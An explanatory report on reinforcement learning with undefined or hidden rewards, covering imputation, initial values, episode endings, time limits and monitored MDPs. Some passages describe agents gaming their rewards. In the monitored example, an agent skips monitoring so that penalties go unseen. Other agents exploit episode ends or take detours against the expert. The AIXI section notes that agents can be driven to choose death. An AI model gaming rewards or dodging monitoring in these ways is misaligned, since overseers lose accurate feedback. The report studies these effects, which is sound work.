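# Reinforcement learning when the reward is undefined in part of the state space

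## What an undefined reward is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or the robot it controls, is called the agent. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that rates the step. Over many steps, it adjusts its choices to collect more reward. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play Atari games and Go, cool data centres and navigate stratospheric balloons.

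In this report, a reward is undefined when the learner has no valid reward for a state or step, whatever the cause. The supervisor may be absent, the sensor may have failed, or the agent may have reached a situation that nobody considered when writing the scoring rule. The standard theory's assumption that a reward arrives after every step fails in these cases.

### One robot, one plant

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, simulate a robot that waters eight house plants on a ten-by-ten grid. The reward is +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one, and −0.2 for pouring water on an empty cell. A single plant is enough to introduce the basic terms. The problem then has two states, dry and wet, and two actions, water and wait. Waiting earns 0, and a wet plant dries out after a while.

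The robot's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Here the best policy is to water when the plant is dry and wait when it is wet. The return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma) for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, delaying a reward by two steps multiplies its contribution by 0.81. The robot can't know its return in advance, so it keeps a value estimate, written Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action. This is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on.

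Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a simple way to improve these estimates from experience. After each step the agent applies one formula:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received and s′ is the state it ended up in. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value estimate among the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the left.

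Suppose all estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The robot waters the dry plant and receives +1, so Q(dry, water) becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.5. It then waters the wet plant and receives −1, so Q(wet, water) drops to −0.5. Next it waits and receives 0, and the plant dries out, so Q(wet, wait) becomes 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. This estimate rises even though waiting earned no reward, because it led to a state where the robot can earn one. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that such estimates converge to the correct values if the learning rate follows a suitable schedule and the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

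Now the robot waters the dry plant a second time and gets no reward value. The formula becomes 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (r + 0.9 × 0.225), which can't be evaluated without r. The standard algorithm doesn't handle this case. In the listing in the textbook section *13.4 Learning from Experiences*, every pass through the loop includes the line "observe reward r and state s′", with no branch for a missing reward.

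If the software doesn't halt, it can handle an undefined reward in three ways. It can insert a number, which statisticians call imputation. If it inserts 0 for r, the estimate for watering the dry plant falls from 0.5 to about 0.35. It can skip the update, which leaves the estimate at 0.5. Or it can predict the reward with a reward model, a function learned from the steps on which rewards did arrive. If that model predicts +1, the estimate rises to about 0.85. The Q-learning formula doesn't determine which treatment to use, so somebody has to choose, and the choice can change which policy the agent learns.

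### Four ways to be without a reward

**The reward exists but is hidden.** *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that learns from its owner's feedback and from sensors in the home. The owner goes out and the robot spills water on the floor. The spill is as bad as it would have been with the owner in the room, so the reward is still negative, but the robot receives only the marker ⊥, meaning "unobserved". *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) adds that deployment can also hide the reward, because a system can go into service in a place where its source of rewards is unavailable.

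An undefined reward differs from a delayed one because it may never arrive. If the robot spills water while its owner is out, the owner may come home, find the puddle and complain. But Parisi and colleagues point out that the water may dry first, or the robot may spill only where the owner won't look. The owner then never complains, despite disliking the spill just as much. Parisi and colleagues want the agent to keep maximising the true rewards, whether or not it sees them, and not to take the lack of a complaint as a sign that the owner doesn't mind.

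A reward can be undefined because nobody has decided what it should be. Suppose a plant-watering robot reaches a flowerpot where the neighbour's cat is asleep. The owner never thought about cats, so there is no hidden reward value to discover. If the owner says over the phone "leave it alone", they are making the decision then, and another owner might decide differently.

This case is awkward because the scoring program still returns a number. If the soil is dry and the robot pours, the program returns +1 whether or not the cat is there, and the training record doesn't show that anything was missing. The case also borders on reward misspecification, a mismatch between the reward an agent is trained on and what its designers want. The reward was wrong if the owner had a preference that the +1 contradicts, and undefined if the owner had no preference. That distinction is blurry here because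 most people would answer the question about the cat at once, and one can argue that the preference was there all along. It is much clearer where the designers, once asked, would disagree among themselves or not know what to say.

**The state lies outside the reward model's data.** A reward model learns from examples but returns a number for any input, including inputs unlike everything it was trained on. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives an example from a simplified video game in which a spaceship fires at targets. The agent gets a reward of -1 for each shot, 10 for a hit and 20 for a bullseye, and the image of the explosion shows whether the shot was a hit or a bullseye. The agent plans ahead with a learned simulator that predicts each pixel of the next image from a patch of seven by five pixels around it. That patch is too small to include a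 bullet just below the target, so the simulator gets some pixels wrong and produces an image that cannot occur in the real game.

The garbled image never appears in the game, so more data from the game can't settle what its reward should be. A reward function could be right about every state the game can reach and still assign any value to this image. Talvitie thinks a reward of 20 would serve planning best, since the image stands for a bullseye, but he notes that this reading holds only for this one flawed simulator. A real plant of an unfamiliar species is also outside the data, but there the owner could supply the reward. In both cases, the learner gets a seemingly reliable number instead of no value.

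**The value is invalid.** A loose cable can make the soil-moisture probe read "bone dry" constantly, so the scoring program rewards the robot for overwatering the plant. Or the program may divide by the number of working sensors when that number is zero and get the special value "not a number" (NaN). The second fault is easier to catch, because a program can test for NaN and discard the step, then treat the reward as missing. Without that test, a single bad reward wipes out the estimate it updates, since ordinary arithmetic with NaN yields NaN, and the error can spread to neighbouring estimates through the "max" term. The test doesn't catch the stuck probe, because the reward it produces is an ordinary number. A true reward exists in that case, as it does when the owner is out, but the program records a false one instead.

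The learner receives a blank in only some of these situations. With the sleeping cat, the garbled image and the stuck probe, it receives an ordinary number, so no rule for handling missing rewards will be triggered.

### Zero rewards and rare rewards

An undefined reward, ⊥, gives no information about what a step earned, unlike a reward of zero. When the robot waited beside the wet plant, it received zero because the step had earned nothing, and the update used that value correctly. The two are easy to confuse because programmers often replace undefined rewards with zero. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studies data in which only some states have reward labels, and the learning method it uses replaces every unknown reward with zero or the lowest possible reward. The learning rule then cannot distinguish a filled-in zero from a real one.

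Zero isn't neutral in general, either. In Talvitie's analysis all rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, so zero is the worst reward an agent can get. For a robot whose other options all have negative rewards, zero is the best. Filling a gap with zero therefore amounts to a claim about how good the state is, and that claim depends on the range of the other rewards.

Sparse rewards are another related but distinct problem. A chess program that receives 1 for a win and 0 for every other move may learn slowly, but each 0 is correct and the program observes all of them. In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) make this distinction, noting that sparse rewards are always observable, even if they are rarely informative. They add that a problem can have frequent, informative rewards almost everywhere and still be hard if the few that matter most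 are hidden.

The usual remedies for sparse and undefined rewards also differ. For sparse rewards, researchers often give the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, so that it eventually reaches a win. The same bonus may lead the household robot to explore every room, but it provides no information about whether the owner minds a puddle.

### Default behaviour

An agent acts in every state it reaches, including those where it has no reward to guide it. Its default behaviour is what it does where reward has not shaped its choice. This behaviour has at least four possible sources.

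- Initialisation: if the software skips every update in some part of the state space, the value estimates there keep their starting values, and those alone (with the rule for breaking ties) decide what the agent does.
- Data: an agent that learns from records of someone else's behaviour can fall back on copying that behaviour, as one variant of Q-learning that Chaudhari and colleagues test does on unlabelled data.
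- Earlier training: a language model that has learned to continue human text brings the habits of that text with it before it receives its first reward.
- Generalisation: a neural network carries what it learned in one state over to others that look similar to it, sometimes wrongly, as when a reward model extends the value of watering from the plants it knows to things that should stay dry.

In ordinary Q-learning, the starting values hardly matter. The textbook listing sets them "arbitrarily", which is harmless as long as experience eventually overwrites all of them. Where no reward ever arrives and the software skips the update, the starting values never change. If they are all equal, the tie-breaking rule decides which action the program takes. One program picks at random, while another always picks the action its author listed first. If that action is steering left, the second program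 will drive steadily into the left-hand wall, and an observer might well think it was doing so on purpose.

People sometimes call such behaviour the agent's "instinct", but the word has no settled technical meaning in this field. "Survival instinct" has a narrower use: it refers to the tendency of pessimistic agents trained on fixed data to stay within the states and actions in that data. This is a specific mechanism and does not describe agents in general. This report uses "instinct" only in connection with mechanisms of that kind.

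### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem covers every problem that meets its assumptions. Kazemipour and colleagues, for instance, define what it means to act as well as possible in the worst case when some rewards are never observable, which no number of trial runs could settle. Mathematics can't determine whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a particular robot in a particular kitchen.

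Parisi and colleagues ran several versions of Q-learning on a three-by-three grid, changing only the treatment of ⊥, and repeated each version from 100 random starting points. Each version reached the same policy in all its runs, so they could attribute the differences between versions to the treatment. Such a test requires an experimenter who knows the rewards hidden from the agent and can score the agent against them. In the sleeping cat example, there is no hidden reward to score against. An experiment can record what the robot does to the cat, but somebody must decide what the robot should have done before anyone can call the result a failure.

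Reports from real systems, unlike experiments on small grids, can show that a fault occurs outside the laboratory and give some idea of how serious its effects are. They provide weaker evidence about causes, because few engineers run a second copy of the system with the fault repaired. Engineers who blame the missing reward, rather than something else that changed in the same week, are usually relying on their reading of the logs.

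## How the treatment of a missing reward changes the best policy

Suppose the plant-watering robot has to choose between two routes. Route D (for "defined") crosses the living room. Each of the first four steps earns −1 for the battery charge it uses, the fifth earns +3 for watering a plant, and the task then ends. Route U (for "undefined") leads at once into a spare room where the robot never receives a reward value. The door locks behind it, so the robot stays there for good. With γ = 0.9, the return of route D is

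−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 + 3 × 0.6561 ≈ −1.47

On route D, the reward for watering the plant is slightly smaller than the penalty for the walk. Whether the robot should still take route D depends on the return from route U, which can't be calculated because its rewards are undefined.

### Filling the gap, or leaving it

If the software fills in the same reward c for every step in the spare room, the return of route U is c + 0.9c + 0.81c + …, which adds up to c/(1 − 0.9), or 10c. With c = 0, route U returns 0, which is more than route D's −1.47, so the robot walks into the spare room and never waters anything. With the worst defined reward, −1, route U returns −10 and the robot takes route D. With the best defined reward, +3, route U returns 30, which favors it even more than c = 0 does. The best route changes at c ≈ −0.147, where both routes return −1.47.

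Filling in the best value is a form of optimism, which is useful in ordinary problems. An agent that expects a high reward in an unfamiliar room goes in, finds little there and lowers its estimate. In the spare room, the agent never observes a reward, so its estimate stays high. Filling in the worst value is pessimism, which Kazemipour and colleagues turn into a formal objective for rewards that stay hidden forever. The drawback is that the robot will also avoid a room full of dry plants. Zero looks like a compromise, and engineers often use it when they train an agent on a fixed set of records.

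When the software skips the update instead, the robot's choice depends on the starting values. If all estimates start at 0, the robot learns that route D is worth −1.47 and then prefers route U, whose starting estimate of 0 has never been updated. If they start at −5, it settles on route D.

Programmers often choose high starting values so that an agent will try everything at least once. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling, 2014) tested this on two Atari games. High starting values sped up learning in Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road before it scores anything. In Private Eye, which has penalties along the way, the optimistic agent took much longer to find out that a state was bad. An optimistic agent that skips updates in the spare room would never find out that the room was bad.

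### Adding 2 to every defined reward

Now the designer adds 2 to every defined reward and changes nothing else in the task. Route D earns +1 on each of four steps and then +5, so its return rises to about 6.72. Missing rewards are still filled in with zero, so route U is still worth 0, and the robot now chooses route D and stays out of the spare room. Adding 0.36 to each defined reward would have been enough to change its choice.

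The table compares the treatments. Route D is worth −1.47 with the original rewards and 6.72 with the raised ones.

| Treatment of the spare room | Value of U, original rewards | Choice | Value of U, rewards raised by 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in 0 | 0 | U | 0 | D |
| Fill in the worst defined reward | −10 | D | 10 | U |
| Fill in the best defined reward | 30 | U | 50 | U |
| Skip updates, starting value 0 | 0 | U | 0 | D |
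| Skip updates, starting value −5 | −5 | D | −5 | D |

Zero is therefore not neutral: a change of scale that seems to be mere bookkeeping is enough to reverse the robot's choice.

The second row is more surprising. The worst defined reward rose with the others, from −1 to +1, yet the pessimistic robot switched to entering the spare room. The cause is Route D, at the other end of the living room, which stops after five steps. The calculation implicitly counts every later step as 0. Before the change, stopping let the robot avoid further rewards of −1. Now stopping means forgoing +1 per step forever, which the robot would still receive in the spare room even under its pessimistic assumption.

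So the example contains two gaps, the spare room and the time after the task is over. If the designer also adds 2 to both, each route gains 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and route D is then worth 18.53. A spare room filled with the old zero, now a 2, is worth 20, which is still 1.47 more than route D. One filled with the worst value is worth 10, which is still less than route D. For every filled-in value, the best choice is the same as it was originally. A robot that skips updates and starts from 0 still switches to route D, unless the designer also raises its starting value by 20.

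Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 which changes to a reward always leave the best policy unchanged. To make such a change, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1), which is −20 when c = 2 and γ = 0.9.

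For tasks that end, the theorem requires the potential of a final state to be 0. The last step of route D should therefore gain 0.9 × 0 − (−20) = 20, but the designer added only 2. With that correction, route D gains 2 × 3.439 + 20 × 0.6561 = 20 in total, the same as in the calculation above. The correction works because shaping then adds the same constant to the return of every policy from a given starting state (*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Müller and Kudenko warn that a uniform shift without the correction can change which policy is best.

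Even when a shift in the rewards doesn't change the best policy, it matters because it changes how the starting values compare with the rewards. An untried action with an estimate of 0 looks attractive next to actions that have earned −1 and unattractive next to actions that have earned +1. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) reports this effect in experiments with neural networks, where lowering all rewards made agents explore more and raising them made agents keep to what they knew. If an agent skips updates when the reward is missing, the effect is permanent because the starting values of those actions are never corrected.

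The effect can also come purely from how the training algorithm works. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports on agents trained with PPO, an algorithm that limits the size of each update. In a standard implementation, the value estimates and the policy share one limit. With γ = 0.92, shifting the reward by 1 on every step changes long-run values by 1/0.08 = 12.5. The resulting errors in the value estimates use up most of the shared limit, so the policy hardly learns.

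### The end of an episode

Most reinforcement learning happens in episodes, such as one game or one attempt at a task. To write an episode's return as an infinite sum, theorists imagine that the agent ends in an absorbing state, which it can never leave and which gives a reward of 0 on every step. The zero is correct in chess, since nothing remains to be won after checkmate. In other tasks, it is a filled-in value like the one in the spare room, and an agent that earns mostly negative rewards has a reason to end the episode quickly.

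Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a sharp version of this for AIXI. AIXI is an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, and no computer could run it. Some of these hypotheses are programs that at some point stop producing predictions, and no algorithm can filter them out. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, the remaining 0.1 is assigned to no observation.

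Martin and colleagues interpret this shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, where death means that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that, for an agent that maximises its return, death has the same value as moving to an absorbing state with reward 0. The zero follows from the formula for expected return, in which outcomes without an observation add nothing to the sum, rather than from a value programmed into the agent.

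Suppose a version of the agent knows its environment, and one available action leads to certain death. That action is worth 0. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at least one other action has a nonzero value, that value must be positive, so the agent avoids death. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward and all of them become negative, every action that leads to survival is worth less than 0, so the agent chooses death, even though the environment is the same. In the standard setting, where the probabilities add up to 1, subtracting 1 from every reward would not change the agent's choices.

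The designer can correct this by adding an explicit death state to the model, with a reward that shifts along with the other rewards. Martin and colleagues also suggest the possibility of exploiting the effect by giving an agent negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so and before it could become a danger. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

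An agent can't correct the implicit zero from experience, because it records nothing after it ends. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI can't learn its risk of dying either, because it only sees histories in which it survived. Its estimate of that risk on its actual path shrinks towards 0, however dangerous the path is.

These theorems depend on reading the missing probability as death, and one of the three authors later questioned that reading. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They find it just as natural to treat it as total ignorance about what comes next, and they explore an agent that assumes the worst continuation. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, so assuming the worst gives the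 same values as assuming death.

Treating a missing reward as zero and assuming the worst case can favor different policies, as a small example from the same paper shows. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction stops before the reward arrives. The rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. Always choosing action 2 has a value of 2/3 if every reward after stopping counts as zero. But the lowest reward in this problem is 1, and if the missing rewards are all 1s, always choosing action 2 has a value of 4/3 and is the better policy. This is the case in the second row of the table. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that the worst case is the right assumption, and they say that their interpretation of the shortfall doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

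The same problem arises in algorithms used in practice. For the Atari games, Machado and colleagues lowered every reward by 1 − γ so that starting values of 0 become optimistic. They point out that this would encourage an agent to finish episodes as fast as possible to avoid further negative rewards. They therefore add a final reward equal to the penalties the agent would have collected by continuing to the maximum episode length, so that it gains no advantage by stopping early.

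*Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) treats the value assigned to the end of an episode as a setting that the designer tunes, down if rewards are positive and up if they are negative. The paper proves that in deterministic tasks where every step gives the same reward, a badly chosen end value can make an agent that discounts future rewards pursue the lowest total reward instead of the highest.

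### Time limits

Researchers commonly stop a training episode after a fixed number of steps and start a new one, to show the agent more varied situations. The rewards after the cutoff are missing because the task would have continued. Treating the cutoff as a true ending sets those rewards to zero.

Suppose a robot earns +1 on every step and could go on forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its state is always worth 10, and the usual update target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the software treats a time limit as a true ending, the target on the last step is only 1, because no future reward is counted. The same state then usually gets a target of 10 but sometimes gets 1, so its estimated value drifts to somewhere in between. If every step earns −1 instead, the estimate becomes too high, and reaching the time limit looks better than continuing.

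Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, called it a common mistake to treat a time limit as an ordinary ending. They found that popular benchmarks encouraged the mistake because their software treated time limits this way by default. A time limit can serve two purposes, and they proposed a different correction for each.

If the time limit is part of the task, as in a timed race, rewards after it don't count, so the value of what follows should be set to zero. The agent must then know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the agent gets 0 for staying where it is, or +1 for jumping into a trap that gives −1 on every later step. The best policy is to jump on the last step. If the episode lasts more than one step, an agent that doesn't know how much time is left can do no better than stay where it is.

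If the limit only serves training, the agent should use its own value estimate of the state where the cut fell in place of the missing rewards. The target for the update is

- r, if the task really ended
- r + γ · v(s′), in every other case, including a time limit

where v(s′) is the estimated value of the state the agent had reached. This is imputation too, but it fills in a prediction of the whole remaining return. Pardo and colleagues call it partial-episode bootstrapping.

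Three agents learned different policies in a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gave a reward of −1, staying still gave 0, and every episode lasted at most three steps. A standard Q-learning agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too few steps left to reach it. An agent given the remaining time as an input stayed still in those cases. An agent with partial-episode bootstrapping headed for the goal worth 50 from everywhere, which is the best policy without the time limit.

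The differences were just as clear in a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forwards. When episodes lasted 300 steps and the robot could observe the time left, it learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain extra distance. This helps in a race but is no use to a robot that has to keep moving. With partial-episode bootstrapping and training episodes of only 200 steps, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Pardo and colleagues repeated their runs with ten random seeds, but only in simulation.

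They also note that the mistake does little harm in some cases, such as when the limit is so long that agents rarely reach it. The bootstrapped value is only as accurate as the agent's prediction for the state where the episode was cut off, so they recommend varying the starting states to give the agent experience of such states. When a length limit cuts off a language model's answer, it is likewise unclear what the missing part was worth.

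### Learning from an expert's example

In adversarial imitation learning, the agent has no reward function and learns from recordings of an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the agent. The software converts D into a reward, so the agent learns to produce steps that resemble the expert's. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that popular algorithms of this kind learn a reward for every step except those after the episode ends, which implicitly get a reward of 0.

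One common formula for the reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Every step is therefore at least as good as having finished, which gives the agent a reason to delay finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrate this with a start state, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes from start to middle to goal in two steps. The agent could instead go to the middle, return to the start and then take the expert's route. They calculate rewards of about 0.3 for the step from start to middle, 0.477 for the step to the goal and almost nothing for the step back, which the expert never takes. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77 and the detour earns 1.06, so the agent does better by not copying the expert. With these rewards, the expert's route earns more only if γ is below roughly 0.73.

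The formula log D has the opposite bias. It is never positive, so every step is a penalty and the agent benefits from ending the episode early, even when the expert's skill is staying upright. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert. Most rewards are then negative, and agents often learn to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

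Kostrikov and colleagues tested how much the sign of the reward contributes on its own by replacing the learned discriminator with one that returned 0.5 at every step. With the formula −log(1 − D), the hopping robot then received the same positive reward whatever it did, and it had no access to the expert's recordings. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than an agent trained to copy the recordings directly. It could learn only to avoid falling over, because a fall ended the episode and stopped the reward. Good results on such a benchmark are therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has learned anything from the expert.

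Kostrikov and colleagues correct this by adding the absorbing state to the recordings of both expert and agent, with an extra input that marks it. The discriminator then learns a reward for it, as it does for any other state. If the expert finishes quickly and the agent doesn't, having finished becomes valuable. They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block in as little time as possible. The agent failed completely with the positive formula and the implicit zero, despite 600 demonstrations, but soon picked up the task when the reward for the end was learned.

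*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from demonstrations or other human feedback, includes two tests for this bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or leave early for a final state. Each step earns +1 in one version, so the agent should stay, and −1 in the other, so it should leave. An algorithm with a built-in preference for long or short episodes can pass one version without learning anything, but will tend to fail the other. The developers of imitation, a software library for this kind of learning, warn users against tasks in which success or failure ends the episode. Such endings tend to speed up training, but someone has to design each one by hand.

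## What can be guaranteed when some rewards are never observed

Whether an agent can be guaranteed to act well without seeing all its rewards depends on how the rewards go missing, so proving such a guarantee requires an exact model of how that happens. The most developed such model extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement-learning problem. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each state-action pair, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action.

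### Environment and monitor

In the monitored Markov decision process, Parisi and colleagues add a second process, the monitor, which determines what the agent sees of the reward. The monitor has states, actions and rewards of its own. In the household example, its state could be whether the owner is at home or how much charge a sensor has left. Phoning the owner could be one of its actions, with a small negative reward for the interruption. Each step then runs as follows:

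1. The agent observes the state of the environment and of the monitor, and chooses an action for each.
2. The environment generates its reward, rᵉ, and the monitor generates its own, rᵐ.
3. The agent receives rᵐ. In place of rᵉ it receives either a number or the symbol ⊥.
4. Both processes move to their next states. The monitor's next state can depend on what the agent did in the environment, for example if the robot rolled out of a sensor's range.

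The agent aims to maximise the expected discounted sum of rᵉ + rᵐ, including every rᵉ it never observes. The monitor's state does not affect rᵉ, so what the robot learns about spilled water while the owner is at home also holds when the owner is out.

Parisi and colleagues use an example with three places, A, B and C, to show what goes wrong if the agent reads ⊥ as 0. The agent can ask for monitoring whenever it moves, and asking doesn't reduce its reward. The best policy is to go back and forth between B and C, for a total reward of 0. An agent that reads ⊥ as 0 can record penalties as 0 by not asking for monitoring. It ends up going back and forth between A and B, for an apparent total of 2 that it doesn't actually earn.

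Seeing the reward is only a means of learning, though. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024), which distinguishes hidden rewards from sparse ones, describes a corridor with a button that turns monitoring on and off. While monitoring is on, the agent sees its rewards but incurs a penalty. Under the best policy, the agent walks to the far end with monitoring off and collects a reward it doesn't see. The agent therefore has to accept the penalty while it is learning and keep monitoring off afterwards.

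### Solvable and unsolvable problems

Kazemipour and colleagues assume the monitor is truthful, meaning it shows either the true environment reward or ⊥. This rules out, for example, a monitor that returns 0 on every step.

Two monitored problems are indistinguishable if they differ only in rewards that the monitor never shows, because the agent gets the same data in both however long it explores. If the monitor shows every reward at least sometimes, only the real problem fits the data, and it is solvable. For that case, *Beyond Optimism* already gave an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy as exploration continues indefinitely.

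A single permanently hidden reward can make it impossible to guarantee that an agent follows the best policy. Suppose the designer of the plant-watering robot knows only that the reward in the spare room is the same on every step and lies between −1 and +3. The route through the living room, which has a return of −1.47, is better than the spare room if the hidden reward is −1, but worse if it is +3. The robot's records are the same in both cases, so it behaves the same way in both and fails to follow the best policy in at least one.

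Some hidden rewards don't affect which policy is optimal. If the designer knew that the reward in the spare room was between −1 and −0.2, the room would be worth at most −2, and the living room would be the better route whatever the exact value. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call a problem solvable if one policy is optimal for all indistinguishable reward functions, so this one would be solvable. They call a problem "hopeless" if any policy could turn out to be optimal. Kazemipour and colleagues define solvability more strictly and call a problem unsolvable if even one reward is never observable.

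### Planning for the worst hidden reward

For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues instead look for the policy that would be optimal if every never-observable reward were r_min, the lowest reward the environment can give. They call this policy minimax-optimal. In a solvable problem, the minimax-optimal policy is the optimal one.

In their example, an agent can go right to a snake, up to gold bars, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never observe which one is on the left. After enough attempts to find out, it treats left as leading to a snake and goes up, even if the treasure is there.

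Suppose the gold is worth 0.1, the treasure 1 and the snake −10, the values that Kazemipour and colleagues use in a larger test. Going left then has the higher expected reward only if the probability of treasure is above about 92%. But a designer who was 99% sure of the treasure would get the same policy, because the objective depends only on r_min, which the designer has to supply, and not on probabilities. If −10 is possible anywhere in the environment, the agent treats every hidden outcome as −10.

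### The algorithm, step by step

Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, builds on MBIE-EB, which Strehl and Littman published in 2008 for problems with visible rewards. An MBIE-EB agent keeps averages of the rewards and transitions it has seen. It adds a bonus of β/√N to each average reward, where N is the number of times it has tried that action in that state, and then follows the policy that would be best if these inflated rewards were the true ones. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after one try and 0.1 after a hundred. An action can therefore look attractive either because it is good or because the agent has rarely tried it, and the agent can find out which by trying it more often.

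The new algorithm has separate bonuses for the environment reward, the monitor reward and the transitions. The environment bonus depends on a count that increases only when the monitor shows the reward. This is sufficient in a solvable problem, but in an unsolvable one, the count for a reward that can never be observed stays at zero. Its bonus therefore never shrinks, and the agent keeps returning to try to observe the reward.

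To prevent this, the algorithm uses r_min for any action whose environment reward the agent has never seen. After a single observation of that reward, it switches back to the average plus bonus. With this rule, the agent may make the opposite mistake and abandon an action before seeing its reward, because a reward that the monitor shows on one try in twenty looks at first like one it never shows.

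The algorithm therefore keeps a second set of value estimates, in which the agent earns credit for observing rewards it has never seen. The credit is an upper estimate of the chance that the next try will reveal the reward. After n failed tries it equals 1 − e^(−b/n), where b is a constant set by the designer. With b = 3, the credit is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. A further bonus favours any rarely tried action.

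The agent pursues one of the two aims in each episode. In an "observe" episode it follows the policy that is best for uncovering rewards, and in an "optimize" episode it follows the pessimistic policy. In the experiments, the number of observe episodes grew with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, which means about seven in the first thousand if the logarithm is natural.

### The bound

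For this algorithm, Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first guarantee for monitored problems that holds after a finite number of steps. With suitable settings, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy π satisfies

V↓(π, s) ≥ V↓*(s) − ε

in its current state s, on all but roughly

|S| · |A| · H / (ε³ · (1 − γ)⁵ · ρ)

steps, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. V↓(π, s) is the value of the policy when every never-observable reward equals r_min, and V↓*(s) is the highest such value that any policy can reach. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, counting environment and monitor together, and H is the maximum length of an episode. The symbol ρ (rho) stands for the smallest probability, other than zero, with which the monitor shows a reward.

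If the least visible reward is observed 5% of the time instead of always, the bound grows by a factor of 20. Halving the permitted error ε multiplies it by 8, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100,000. These figures are useless for planning a training run, and Kazemipour and colleagues say the same of the settings that the theorem prescribes. However, they show that essentially no algorithm can avoid the dependence on ρ in a simpler problem with only one state, so this dependence does not come merely from the method of proof.

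Both sides of the inequality are worst-case values. The real hidden rewards can't be lower than r_min, so the policy is guaranteed to earn at least its worst-case value. The theorem doesn't limit how far the policy falls short of the best one for the real rewards. It also compares policies only from the agent's current state, so if the agent has already done something irreversible, the comparison is with the best that is still possible.

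### Tests of the algorithm

The comparison algorithm was Directed-E², the method from *Beyond Optimism* and the strongest one available. Each result is an average over 30 runs.

In River Swim, the agent can drift left to an easy reward of 0.1 or swim against a current to reach a reward of 1. All rewards were visible, so this tested exploration alone, and Monitored MBIE-EB did clearly better. The more relevant test was Bottleneck, a grid with the gold, the treasure and the snake, plus several cells where the agent always gets ⊥. A button switches monitoring on, which reduces the reward by 0.2 per step. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to walk to the treasure, avoid the ⊥ cells and turn monitoring off. Directed-E² kept entering the ⊥ cells because it starts with random reward estimates and never gets data to correct them for those cells.

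Monitored MBIE-EB still found the minimax-optimal policy with a button that revealed rewards only 5% of the time, though much more slowly. It needed about 30% fewer steps when given a correct model of the monitor in advance. It beat Directed-E² on 43 of 48 benchmark problems and matched it on the other 5.

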